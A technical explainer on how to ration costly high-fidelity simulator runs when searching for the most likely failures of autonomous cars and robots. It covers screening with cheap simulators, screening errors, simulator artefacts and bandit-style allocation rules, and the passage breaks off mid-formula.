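# Allocating expensive simulator tests to find the most likely failures of an autonomous system

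## What is being searched for, and why expensive tests must be rationed

Developers of autonomous cars, robots and aircraft test them in simulation before they go into service and again with every software update. The simulator creates a situation, the control software responds, and a safety measure records how close the outcome came to an accident. Simulating one situation accurately can take minutes of computing, and the situations worth trying are practically unlimited, so most never get an accurate run. Testers use faster, cruder simulators to look through many situations and keep the accurate simulator for a few. How they should choose those few depends on what they want to find, which is often the failures most likely to happen in operation rather than the worst possible failure or the overall failure rate.

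### Scenarios, scores and failures

Emergency braking for a pedestrian is a simple example. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested it on Autoware Mini, a driving system that also runs on an experimental Lexus at the University of Tartu. The car drives down a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers define the test: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the approaching car triggers the crossing. A scenario, x, is one complete choice of such numbers. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call this a concrete scenario, and call the set of allowed ranges a logical scenario. Only concrete scenarios can be run, so "scenario" on its own means a concrete one.

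A scenario can take many more than three numbers to describe. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use 384 numbers for each driving scenario. A scenario can also unfold over time. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, start every run with the car 55 m from a crosswalk, travelling at 11.2 m/s, and the pedestrian at the edge of the street, walking at 1.0 m/s. At each step, their search then chooses how the pedestrian moves and how noisy the car's measurements are.

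Testers treat the system under test as a black box: they supply an input x and observe the outcome without looking inside. A safety score f(x) reduces the outcome to one number. For the braking case, f(x) can be the smallest gap between car and pedestrian while the car is still moving, and Sorokin and colleagues count a gap of less than 1 m as a failure. That 1 m is the threshold γ, and a scenario fails when f(x) ≤ γ. A graded score helps guide the search because gaps of 1.2 m and 12 m both pass, but only the smaller one is a reason to test similar scenarios. Some systems give only a pass or a fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural network that either detects or misses the runway in camera images taken during an approach.

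The last component is the operating distribution p(x), the probability of meeting each scenario in use. This probability is higher for a pedestrian walking at a normal pace than for one sprinting.

### Three goals

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the most likely failure as the solution of a constrained maximisation. In the notation above:

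$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;p(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\le\gamma$$

The constraint makes the search difficult because nearly every scenario passes, and p(x) gives no guidance towards failure when a scenario passes. Corso and colleagues address this by minimising a single function that equals the safety score when a scenario passes and −p(x) when it fails. This directs the search first towards smaller gaps and then, within the failing region, towards more probable scenarios.

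A varied set of likely failures is a looser goal. With a budget of B expensive runs, testers want

$$X_B=\{x_1,\dots,x_K\},\qquad f(x_i)\le\gamma\ \text{for every } i,\qquad K\le B$$

with K large and the members unlike one another. This is the formulation of Parashar and colleagues with the sign of the score reversed; they also average the score over repeated runs, because the same scenario can turn out differently twice. Their formula contains no p(x), so likelihood has to enter through the rule that picks the runs. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, ask for it outright. Working at Waymo, they want failures that are both relatively probable and new, because engineers are usually at work already on the ones they know.

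The failure rate is a single number, the total probability of everything that fails:

$$P(f(X)\le\gamma)=\int \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,p(x)\,dx$$

where the indicator **1** equals one for a failing scenario and zero otherwise.

The most likely failure can account for only a small part of the failure rate. Suppose one failing scenario has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and elsewhere a group of 500 similar scenarios also fail, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The lone scenario is the most likely failure, but the group contributes fifty times as much to the failure rate. A search that stops at the most likely failure misses the group entirely. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) lists convergence on a single failure as the main drawback of methods that search for individual failures.

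Moss and colleagues argue that the goal should be to estimate the failure rate, because a good estimate requires a map of all the failures, and that map also shows which one is most probable. This seems right when the map is good. With only a few dozen runs, however, a run that helps estimate the rate may not help find the most likely failure. For example, a run at the uncertain edge of a large failing region may greatly improve the estimate but have no chance of finding the most likely failure. A run that settles whether a very probable scenario fails may barely improve the estimate.

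### Why likely failures, and likely according to what

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that p(x) matters because, in many domains, a search can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any software to avoid the crash. A search for severity alone will keep producing such crashes, which give the engineer little to repair.

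Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with old data from IBM, where more than 60% of the faults in large software systems were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one 5-year bug prevents as many failures as fixing a thousand 5,000-year bugs. Severity also matters, but the formulas above don't account for it once a scenario has crossed the threshold. A tester who cares about severity can tighten γ, or choose a score such as impact speed, and then search for the most likely serious failure.

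"Most likely" also has a technical weakness. For a continuous quantity, p(x) is a density, meaning probability per unit of x, and its peak can move when the tester describes the same situations using a different variable. Suppose pedestrians' speeds are spread evenly between 1 and 2 m/s, and the car fails for those slower than 1.1 m/s and those faster than 1.9 m/s. By speed, all the failures are equally likely. If the tester instead describes each pedestrian by the time T needed to cross 3 m, which runs from 1.5 to 3 seconds, the density becomes 3/T² per second. That is one third for the slowest pedestrian and four thirds for the fastest, so the fastest pedestrian is now the most likely failure, four times as likely as the slowest. The failure rate is 20% under both descriptions.

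Statisticians know this problem from estimation, where they often report the peak of a distribution as their best guess. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) shows that a suitable change of variables can put the peak at any point, whatever the data. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) defines the peak geometrically, so that it doesn't move when the variables change. Structural engineers use a convention instead. In the first-order reliability method, described in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021), they convert all variables into independent standard normal ones, and the most likely failure point is then the failing point closest to the origin. This convention makes two teams' answers comparable, but it doesn't make the chosen coordinates the only correct ones.

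Lee and colleagues allow p(x) to come from either expert judgement or data. Sinha and colleagues use a list of 44,911 logged segments of real driving, all weighted equally, so each failing segment is as likely as any other when taken individually. Their method treats a segment as more likely when more of the others lie close to it in the numerical encoding of the segments, so the result still depends on the choice of coordinates, through the encoding. A situation that occurs in one segment out of a million has only about a 4% chance of appearing in a log of that size, and if it is absent, its probability in the test is zero.

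Sorokin and colleagues give each variable a permitted range instead of using p(x). They can count the failures they find but cannot rank them by how often they would happen.

### What random testing costs

The obvious way to find likely failures is to draw scenarios at random from p(x) and run each one in the accurate simulator. Failures then turn up in proportion to their probability, so common ones tend to appear early. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither testing at random nor choosing scenarios deliberately is better in every case.

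The trouble is the number of runs. If the failure rate is P, then n random runs include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-P)}$$

which for P = 1 in 10,000 comes to about 30,000. At five minutes a run, that is 104 days of computing. Five minutes is no exaggeration: in the slowest of the set-ups that Sorokin and colleagues tried, the accurate simulator took 320 seconds per test on average. A hundred machines would bring the wait down to about a day, but the bill stays the same and arrives again with each new software release.

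If a system fails about once in 10,000 simulator runs, random testing takes about 10,000 runs on average to find one failure, which need not be the most likely one. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a hundred failures, and therefore about a million runs. At five minutes per run, that is nine and a half years on one machine. A system that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many runs, so testing takes longer as the system improves. Failures are rarer still on real roads, where Zhao and colleagues estimate that testing requires millions or billions of miles.

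### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces real conditions. Koren and colleagues describe a high-fidelity simulator as one that models the sensors and the vehicle's dynamics in detail and runs the complete driving software, and a low-fidelity simulator as one that lacks most or all of these features.

In the braking case the accurate simulator is CARLA, which generates readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and computes the car's motion with rigid-body physics. The cheap one hands the software the true positions of all obstacles, so that the system has nothing to perceive, and moves the car by a "bicycle model", a few equations that treat it as having one front and one rear wheel. For FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich, the accurate simulator is BeamNG, with photorealistic scenes and soft-body physics, and the cheap one is CommonRoad, a flat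 two-dimensional world. Sorokin and colleagues report these average times per test, search overhead included:

| Test | Cheap simulator | High-fidelity simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian braking | 16 s | 30 s |
| Autoware Mini, another car cutting in | 15 s | 28 s |
| FrenetiX, highway lane change | 80 s | 320 s |

A screening test can still take a substantial fraction of the computing time of an accurate run. Screening 100 braking scenarios takes as much time as 54 accurate runs, and screening 100 lane changes takes as much as 25. Screening is worthwhile only if it saves more accurate runs than that, and the ratio differs greatly between applications. For a walking robot, Parashar and colleagues had a screening test that took 2 seconds, and they could run 2,000 of them. For a robot arm, the screening test was itself a photorealistic simulation that took about 83 seconds,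 and they could run only 110. Simplifying the traffic or the software under test can also save time. Sinha and colleagues mention replaying other road users who do not react to the car, or substituting a simpler version of the planner.

Any shortcut can report a failure that does not occur in the high-fidelity simulator (a spurious failure) or overlook one that does (a missed failure). Only the high-fidelity result determines whether a test counts as a failure.

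### The loop the methods share

Most of the methods follow the same steps. Testers screen a large pool of scenarios in a low-fidelity simulator. An allocation rule then uses the results so far to choose one scenario or a small batch to run in the high-fidelity simulator. The testers update their estimate of where failures lie, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule is met.

Parashar and colleagues follow this pattern closely. They begin with the results of a small set of expensive tests and fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of runs not yet made. In each round they select candidates that differ from everything already tested, and combine the surrogate's predictions with results from inexpensive tests to estimate which will fail. They group the predicted failures into b clusters, run the scenario nearest the centre of each, and refit the model. After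 T rounds they have used their budget of B = Tb runs.

The steps vary considerably in other methods. Moss and colleagues screen scenarios with the surrogate model alone, without a low-fidelity simulator. Sorokin and colleagues learn beforehand from scenarios run in both simulators, then decide for each new scenario whether the low-fidelity result is good enough. Koren and colleagues complete a search in the low-fidelity simulator before using the accurate one. Their search uses adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. When the goal is to estimate the failure rate, methods often choose scenarios by importance sampling, which favours failing scenarios and corrects for the bias afterwards.

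In a search for the most likely failure, once the accurate simulator has confirmed a failure with probability q, the testers can drop every scenario whose probability is q or less, however badly it might end. Establishing that the confirmed failure is the most likely one is harder, because they must rule out failure in every scenario whose probability is above q, and those are mostly ordinary situations that the system handles well. A search over continuous variables can't run them all, so in practice it returns the most likely failure found so far.

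According to Corso and colleagues, testers usually stop when they have found a failure or covered enough of the space of scenarios. Zhao and colleagues object to the second criterion because the share of the space covered does not translate into a probability that the system will fail in use. Parashar and colleagues stop when the testing budget runs out.

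## What a cheap simulator can and cannot screen out

Testers can use a cheap simulator to screen scenarios, following up the ones it flags and setting the rest aside. This screening can produce spurious failures or miss real ones, and the two errors do very different amounts of harm.

One run of the expensive simulator exposes a spurious failure, but a missed failure stays hidden because the testers have already discarded the scenario. Allocating the expensive runs better among the flagged scenarios can't recover it. If the discarded scenario is more probable than every failure the testers confirm, they will name the wrong failure as most likely and won't be able to detect the error from their results.

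The failures that a cheap simulator misses also tend to share a cause. The cheap simulator in the braking example leaves out perception, so it can't reproduce a failure that starts with the laser scanner losing a pedestrian, however many times the testers run it. A simulator that catches 80% of failures may catch nearly all the planning failures and none of the perception failures.

### A worked example

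Suppose testers draw 10,000 scenarios from the operating distribution, and 100 of them would fail in the high-fidelity simulator. The cheap simulator flags 80% of those failures and 5% of the safe scenarios.

| Cheap result | Truly fails | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The cheap simulator correctly clears about 95% of safe scenarios, but only 14% of the scenarios it flags are real failures. Safe scenarios outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the real failures it catches. The flagged set is still useful, because a scenario in it is about 14 times as likely to fail as one drawn at random.

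The 20 missed failures are now one in 471 of the passes. To look for them, testers can audit the passes by rerunning a random sample in the high-fidelity simulator. The chance that n audits find none of the 20 is

$$\left(1-\frac{20}{9425}\right)^{n}$$

With n = 300, the testers have about a 53% chance of finding no missed failures, after using half as many expensive runs as the whole shortlist needs. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 1,410 audits, or about 1,310 if they never draw the same scenario twice.

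A clean audit is also weak evidence that the screening worked. If the testers audit 300 of the 9,425 passes and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the passes fail. But 1% is 94 scenarios, more than the 80 failures that screening found, so screening could still have missed over half of all the failures.

Rerunning a random sample of the cheap simulator's passes in the expensive simulator gives an unbiased estimate of how much screening missed. To find the most likely failure, it makes more sense to rerun the passes from highest to lowest p(x), starting with those more probable than the most likely failure confirmed so far, because only they could replace it.

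Simulated passes that lie near known failures are another good place to look for failures the simulator missed. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an early comparison of a photorealistic simulator with a real test track. A car running the Apollo driving software turned right while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and walked on. From 1,294 simulated tests, the researchers picked two scenarios that failed, three that passed but were similar to failing ones, and two that passed and were similar only to safe ones. On the track, 5 of 8 runs of the failed scenarios were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. Of the runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 1 of 10 was unsafe in the group near failures and 0 of 5 in the other group.

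These counts are too small to give a rate. In the unsafe pass, the gap between the centres of the car and the pedestrian was 5.85 m in simulation, wider than in one of the two supposedly robust scenarios, but only 1.94 m on the track. The failures around this scenario were a better clue than its own score, which did not indicate the danger. A tester who audited only the narrowest passes could therefore have overlooked it.

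### When screening pays for itself

Let one expensive run cost 1 and one cheap run cost r. Every scenario gets a cheap run, and a share φ of them also get an expensive one, so the average cost per scenario is r + φ. If a share p of scenarios truly fail and the cheap simulator catches a share s of those, each scenario yields a confirmed failure with probability p·s. The cost per confirmed failure is then

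$$\frac{r+\varphi}{p\,s}$$

Random testing in the high-fidelity simulator costs 1/p. In the example, p is 0.01, s is 0.8 and φ is 0.0575, which gives these costs, counted in expensive runs:

| Method | r | Cost per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random expensive testing | none | 100 |
| Screening, cheap run 1.8 times faster | 0.56 | 77 |
| Screening, cheap run 4 times faster | 0.25 | 38 |
| Screening, cheap run 100 times faster | 0.01 | 8 |

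The factors 1.8 and 4 are the ones that Sorokin and colleagues measured for pedestrian braking and for the highway lane change in *SimFusion*.

Screening beats random testing when r + φ < s. If u is the share of safe scenarios that the cheap simulator wrongly flags, then φ = ps + (1 − p)u, and the condition becomes

$$r<(1-p)(s-u)$$

When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to one, so the cheap run saves time only if it takes less than about s − u times as long as the accurate run. Medical statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to grade diagnostic tests. In the example the limit is 0.74, so even a cheap run that takes 70% as long as the accurate one would save a little time.

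Extra speed stops helping fairly soon. Even if the cheap runs took no time, testers would still need 7.2 expensive runs per confirmed failure, because they have to work through the wrongly flagged scenarios. Starting from the simulator that is 100 times faster, halving the share of wrongly flagged scenarios reduces the total from the equivalent of 8.4 expensive runs to 5.3, whereas a further tenfold increase in speed reduces it only to 7.3.

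The example assumes a more accurate cheap simulator than those in the *SimFusion* experiments, which caught at most about a quarter of the failures and ran at most about 4 times faster than their accurate partners. With s at most about 0.25 and r at least about 0.25, r + φ exceeds s. Plain screening would therefore have taken longer per failure found than random testing on the accurate simulator, if those rates also hold for scenarios drawn at random (some of the sample came from a search). Sorokin and colleagues had good reason to predict where the two simulators would disagree instead of trusting every cheap pass. Even with those predictions, 20% of the cheap passes they sampled in the braking case and 16% in the lane change failed when rerun on the accurate simulator.

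### Keeping the doubtful scenarios

Testers can trade one error against the other by moving the threshold for the cheap run. In the braking case, they might flag every scenario with a gap under 2 m, although only a gap under 1 m counts as a failure. Suppose this raises the share of failures caught from 80% to 95%, and the share of safe scenarios wrongly flagged from 5% to 15%. Missed failures then fall from 20 to 5, while the shortlist grows from 575 scenarios to 1,580.

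How much a longer shortlist adds to the total computation depends on the cheap simulator's speed. If it is 100 times faster than the expensive one, each confirmed failure takes the equivalent of 18 expensive runs instead of 8. If it is only 1.8 times faster, the figure falls slightly, from 77 to 75, because screening already takes up most of the budget and the extra failures found more than offset the added runs. Testers with a slow cheap simulator should therefore be quite liberal about what they flag.

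Random variation is another reason to keep a doubtful scenario. On the test track, one scenario produced gaps ranging from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. With that much variation, one passing run in either simulator is weak evidence that the system will reliably pass the scenario.

Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, deal with this kind of noise. They choose good designs from a finite list, such as inventory policies, but the same logic applies to test scenarios. They run every candidate several times and compute a confidence region for the candidates' true performance. They drop a candidate only if nothing in that region would make it acceptable. A tester looking for failures would keep a scenario whenever the confidence interval for its average safety score includes values at or below γ.

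At 95% confidence, each scenario that truly fails on average then has at least a 95% chance of staying on the list. With 100 such scenarios, the rule could lose five on average. Zhao and Eckman also describe a stricter guarantee, a 95% chance that all the failing scenarios stay on the list. Keeping every scenario would satisfy both guarantees, so a rule is useful only if it also produces a short list.

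Both guarantees cover sampling noise but not simulator error. If the cheap simulator leaves out perception, more runs narrow the interval around the wrong score. The testers then discard the scenario with greater confidence, even though the system still fails in it.

### Finding out how wrong the cheap simulator is

The calculations above assume that the testers know s and u. The wrongly flagged share is easy to estimate because safe scenarios are plentiful. The share of failures caught is much harder to estimate because it requires a sample of true failures found without screening. At a failure rate of 1%, testers need about 3,000 expensive runs on randomly chosen scenarios to collect 30 failures. Even with 30 failures, an estimate of 80% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. By comparison, in the example with the fastest cheap simulator, screening all 10,000 scenarios and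 confirming the shortlist takes the equivalent of only 675 expensive runs.

Testers collect failures by searching for them, so the mix they collect can differ from the failures the system will meet in use. Zhao and colleagues observe that the field still lacks rigorous ways to measure a simulator's fidelity and translate it into a level of risk.

Testers also cannot safely borrow error rates from another system. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems leave their lane. When they searched in one simulator and reran a sample of the failures in two others, an average of 47% were confirmed. The standard was strict, since a road had to fail in all five repeats in both of the other simulators, and they did not treat any of the three simulators as the accurate one. The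 remaining 53% are therefore not all spurious, but they show how much a search's results can depend on the choice of simulator. Searching makes this dependence worse than random sampling would, because a search moves toward whatever looks like trouble in the simulator, whether or not it is real.

Searching in two simulators at once, and favouring roads on which both gave similar results, raised the average to 70%. Part of that gain is automatic, because a road that already fails in two simulators only has to fail in one more. With the same pair of simulators, the third confirmed 99% of the failures for one lane-keeping system and 25% for another. The error rates depend on the combination of simulator and system under test, so testers have to measure them again when the system changes substantially.

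### Tuning the cheap simulator to agree

Many simulators have dozens of settings that trade accuracy for speed. Lowering those that don't affect the system under test saves time without changing the test result. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) learned such settings automatically for a commercial 3D driving simulator. It varied 16 of them, including the number of simulation steps per second, shadows, lens effects, the camera's viewing distance and the number of times a laser beam bounces. The system under test detected vehicles and people in camera images, located them with LiDAR, and braked when it predicted that one would come too close.

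In each training run, Schlichting and colleagues drew a scenario from one of eight types, taken from a classification of crashes involving autonomous vehicles. They ran it at full fidelity and again with a trial combination of settings. The trial succeeded if both runs gave the same verdict and the trial run took no more than a fixed fraction of the full run's time. They repeated the experiment with limits of 20%, 30% and 40%.

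For every value of every setting, such as shadows on or shadows off, they counted successes and losses. These counts define a beta distribution, which describes the plausible range of that value's true success rate. They chose the next combination by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number from each distribution and takes the value with the highest draw for each setting. A value with a good record is usually chosen, but a value with few trials has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen too. They used the same method to learn which scenario parameters lead to failure, counting a failure at full fidelity as a success.

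After 500 training runs, they evaluated the result on 100 further runs. The baseline drew scenarios uniformly and ran them at full fidelity.

| Time limit | Share of runs finding a failure | Mean cost per run | Failures per unit of time, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.26 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.25 | 18.0 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7.9 |

The 18-fold gain comes from runs that took a quarter as long and were each more than four times as likely to find a failure. Only the shorter run time comes from tuning the simulator. The higher failure rate comes from better scenarios, which would have helped at full fidelity too. Even though training ran every scenario twice, the method had found more failures than the baseline within 50 to 80 minutes. On two new types of scenario, Schlichting and colleagues found failures 50 to 100% faster by starting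 from the learned settings than by starting from scratch.

They learned each setting independently of the others, which they acknowledge may be too simple. Their scenarios also have no assigned probabilities of occurring in operation, so the gain is in finding failures regardless of how likely they are.

Tuning a cheap simulator to agree with an accurate one is risky when failures are rare. In the example with 10,000 scenarios, the two agree 95% of the time. A simulator that passed every scenario would agree 99% of the time and run instantly, but it would find no failures. This risk was fairly low in *SAVME*, because 17% of even the uniformly drawn scenarios failed and training shifted towards failures. For a system that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, testers would have to penalise missed failures more heavily than spurious ones, or tune the simulator on a sample that contains many failures.

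### Failures that belong to the simulator

Everything above assumes that the high-fidelity simulator's verdict is correct. An October 2026 audit of robot benchmarks gives a reason to check that verdict too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIMUGUARD, a tool that records every physics step of a simulated task and can replay the task exactly. In one recording, a robot controlled by a model called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records this as a failure of the control model.

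Zhou and colleagues traced these ejections to PhysX, the physics engine behind the benchmark. A fixed numerical threshold in its collision detection mishandles the very small triangles that make up thin walls. The engine then calculates an overlap between the can and the basket when they are not touching, and removes it in one 4-millisecond step. The median false overlap is 21.5 mm, and moving a can that far in one step takes a speed of 5.4 m/s.

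On five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA failed 44 times, and 40 of those failures contained such an artefact. Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 with the robot's recorded commands unchanged, but limited how fast the physics engine could push the ejected object away. Twenty-one of the replays passed. The artefacts could also hide failures, for example when an ejected can lands back in the basket. Of 19 successful runs that contained an artefact, 10 failed on replay.

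A replay can't show how the control model would have reacted if the can had stayed put, so the more direct test was to repair the engine and run the tasks again. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 in the original engine, and none of the new runs contained an artefact. Its success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed, which suggests that the repair did not simply make tasks easier in general.

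A search for the most likely failure is especially prone to this kind of error. Setting a can down in a basket has a high probability under the operating distribution, so a false failure there would rank near the top of the list. Rerunning the top-ranked failures in a different physics engine is a reasonable precaution. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 resting positions near the recorded one, the can flew out in 91% of them in PhysX and in 5% in another engine, MuJoCo.

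SIMUGUARD's detector is also a screening test and makes the same two kinds of error. On the can task, engineers reviewed 40 flagged clips and judged 37 of them physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags they checked were correct, and 1 of 200 unflagged runs contained an artefact. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the detector to select runs for a person to examine, and use the human review to calculate the corrected scores for those two benchmarks.

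## Dividing a fixed number of expensive runs among shortlisted scenarios

Screening often leaves a longer shortlist than testers can check. In the example with 10,000 scenarios, screening flagged 575, and a team with time for 50 expensive runs has to choose among them. If the expensive simulator always gives the same outcome for the same scenario, one run per scenario is enough, and the testers only have to choose the order. If outcomes vary, they also have to decide how many times to run each scenario.

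### A repeatable simulator

Each shortlisted scenario has a relative likelihood, w, which is its probability under the operating distribution divided by that of the most likely scenario on the list. It also has a failure chance, q, which is the estimated probability that it will produce a failure in the high-fidelity simulator, given its screening result. The screening errors described above affect q. Let w\* be the relative likelihood of the most likely failure found so far, or zero if none has been found.

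Suppose the testers have one run left and want the best failure on their record to be as likely as possible. If the scenario they run passes, the record stays as it was. If it fails and is likelier than the current best, the record rises from w\* to w. A failure less likely than the current best adds nothing. The expected gain from running the scenario is therefore

$$q\cdot\max(0,\;w-w^{*})$$

The one-step rule is to run the scenario with the largest expected gain, update w\*, and repeat until the budget runs out. If some scenarios take longer to simulate, the testers can divide each scenario's expected gain by its running time.

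The rule also helps decide when to use an expensive run on a scenario that passed screening. In the earlier example, 14% of the flagged scenarios and 0.2% of those that passed were real failures. Before any failure is found, a scenario that passed is worth running ahead of a flagged one only if it is more than about 66 times as likely to occur. Such ratios are common when probabilities span several orders of magnitude.

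### Five candidates and two runs

Take five candidates whose outcomes are independent, and a budget of two runs.

| Candidate | Relative likelihood w | Failure chance q | Expected gain of a first run, q·w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Under the one-step rule, the testers run C first. If it fails, w\* becomes 0.4, and running D or E can no longer improve on it. B then has the largest remaining gain, at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If C passes, B and D tie at 0.18. The expected likelihood of the best failure found is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.32, counting zero when both runs pass.

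| Method | First run | Second run | Expected likelihood of best failure | Chance of finding any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest q | E | D | 0.19 | 99.5% |
| Highest w | A | B | 0.22 | 33.5% |
| One-step rule | C | B if C fails; B or D if C passes | 0.32 | 65% or 95% |
| Best adaptive plan | B | A if B fails; C if B passes | 0.326 | 65% |

Ranking by q almost always finds a failure, but never one of the three likeliest scenarios, while ranking by w usually finds nothing. After C passes, the one-step rule scores B and D equally because they give the same expected likelihood. However, running D gives a 95% overall chance of finding some failure, compared with 65% for B, so D is the better choice for a team that needs a failure to repair.

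The best plan starts with B, even though C has the higher expected gain. Running both B and C averages 0.32 in either order. The best plan averages 0.006 more because its second run depends on the first result. If C runs first and the system fails, B is still worth testing because it is more likely than C. If B runs first and the system fails, C no longer matters, and the testers can try A instead. The system fails in B 30% of the time, and A then adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 on average, which gives the extra 0.006.

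In general, a failure makes every less likely candidate redundant, so testing a likelier candidate early can free a later run. The one-step rule leaves out this benefit because it is calculated as if each run were the last. The loss here is under 2%. With three runs there is no loss, because starting with B or with C gives an average of 0.3995, provided the testers break the tie in favour of B. Running all five candidates would give 0.417. Planning several runs ahead takes much more calculation as the list grows, and would gain little in this example.

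Independence is a stronger assumption. If B and C describe nearly the same manoeuvre, a pass in B should lower the estimate for C. The one-step rule still works if the testers update every q after each run, using a statistical model that shares information between similar scenarios.

### Certifying the most likely failure on the list

If a run confirms a failure and every likelier candidate has passed, that failure is the most likely one on the list. Those runs are enough to prove this without an estimate of q, and running less likely candidates cannot change the result.

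If the testers ran C first and it failed, A and B would both be more likely and still untested. The probability that C is the most likely failure on the list would then be the probability that both would pass, 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5%, and certifying it would take two more runs. If they started with B and it failed, one run of A would identify the most likely failure, whether A passed or failed. Within two runs, the best adaptive plan therefore certifies the most likely failure 30% of the time, and the one-step rule never does. Testers who work down the list in decreasing order of w can certify the first failure they find, because every more likely scenario has already passed. In the example, this takes about three runs on average.

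The two aims coincide when every candidate has the same q, as happens when the low-fidelity simulator gives only a pass or a fail and the testers know nothing else about its errors. The one-step rule then amounts to running the flagged scenarios in order of likelihood. The first failure found is certain to be the most likely one on the list, because every likelier scenario has already passed. If each scenario has a 14% chance of failing, finding that failure takes about seven runs on average, even though the list holds 575 scenarios.

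The certificate covers only the scenarios on the list. In the earlier example, screening missed 20 of the 100 failures. If screening is equally likely to miss any failure, however likely that failure is to occur, the most likely failure has a one in five chance of not being on the list. To extend the certificate beyond the list, testers have to complete the audit described earlier of the more likely scenarios that passed screening.

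### When the same scenario can pass or fail

In some simulators, a scenario can end differently from run to run, for instance because the testers fixed the speeds and positions but not the sensor noise. Let θ be the share of repeated runs in which a scenario fails. Its probability of occurring and ending in failure is proportional to w·θ, so a natural goal is to find the scenario with the largest w·θ. The testers know w but have to estimate θ from a limited number of runs.

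They could instead call a scenario a failure when its average safety score is at or below γ, and look for the most likely such scenario. Zhao and Eckman point to work by Yan and colleagues (2012) and Jia and colleagues (2013) on problems like this, where one quantity is known exactly and another has to be simulated to determine whether it meets a threshold. Bandit researchers call a similar problem "best feasible arm identification", as in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025). The word "arm" comes from the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Here, each candidate scenario is an arm and each simulator run is a pull. The methods below look for the arm with the highest average, so they apply directly to w·θ.

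### Successive halving

The simplest approach is to give every candidate the same number of runs. With 16 candidates and 64 runs, each gets four, including those the first two runs clearly rule out.

Successive halving divides the budget equally among rounds instead. In each round, the testers run every remaining candidate equally often and then drop the worse half. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for random outcomes, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) extended its analysis to measurements that are not random draws. With n candidates and a budget of B runs, each of the |S| candidates left in a round receives

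$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{B}{|S|\,\lceil\log_2 n\rceil}\right\rfloor$$

further runs. The brackets mean rounding down and up. For 16 candidates and 64 runs, the schedule is

| Round | Candidates | Runs for each | Runs in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The two finalists end with 15 runs each, nearly four times as many as under equal allocation. An older method, successive rejects, drops one candidate at a time.

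For failure searches, the weak point is the first round. A scenario that fails in 30% of repeats has a 70% chance of passing its only run, and it is then eliminated if eight others fail theirs. If fewer than eight candidates fail, all the passes tie at zero, and it is better to fill the remaining places by ranking the tied candidates by w·q, using the screening result, than by choosing at random. The testers could also start with only eight candidates. With the same budget, each would get two runs in the first round, and the chance of this scenario passing both would be 49%, but the other eight scenarios would never get an expensive run.

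In theory, successive halving is hard to improve on by much. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) quotes a result by Carpentier and Locatelli, who showed that with K candidates and T runs the probability of choosing the wrong one is, apart from constants, at least

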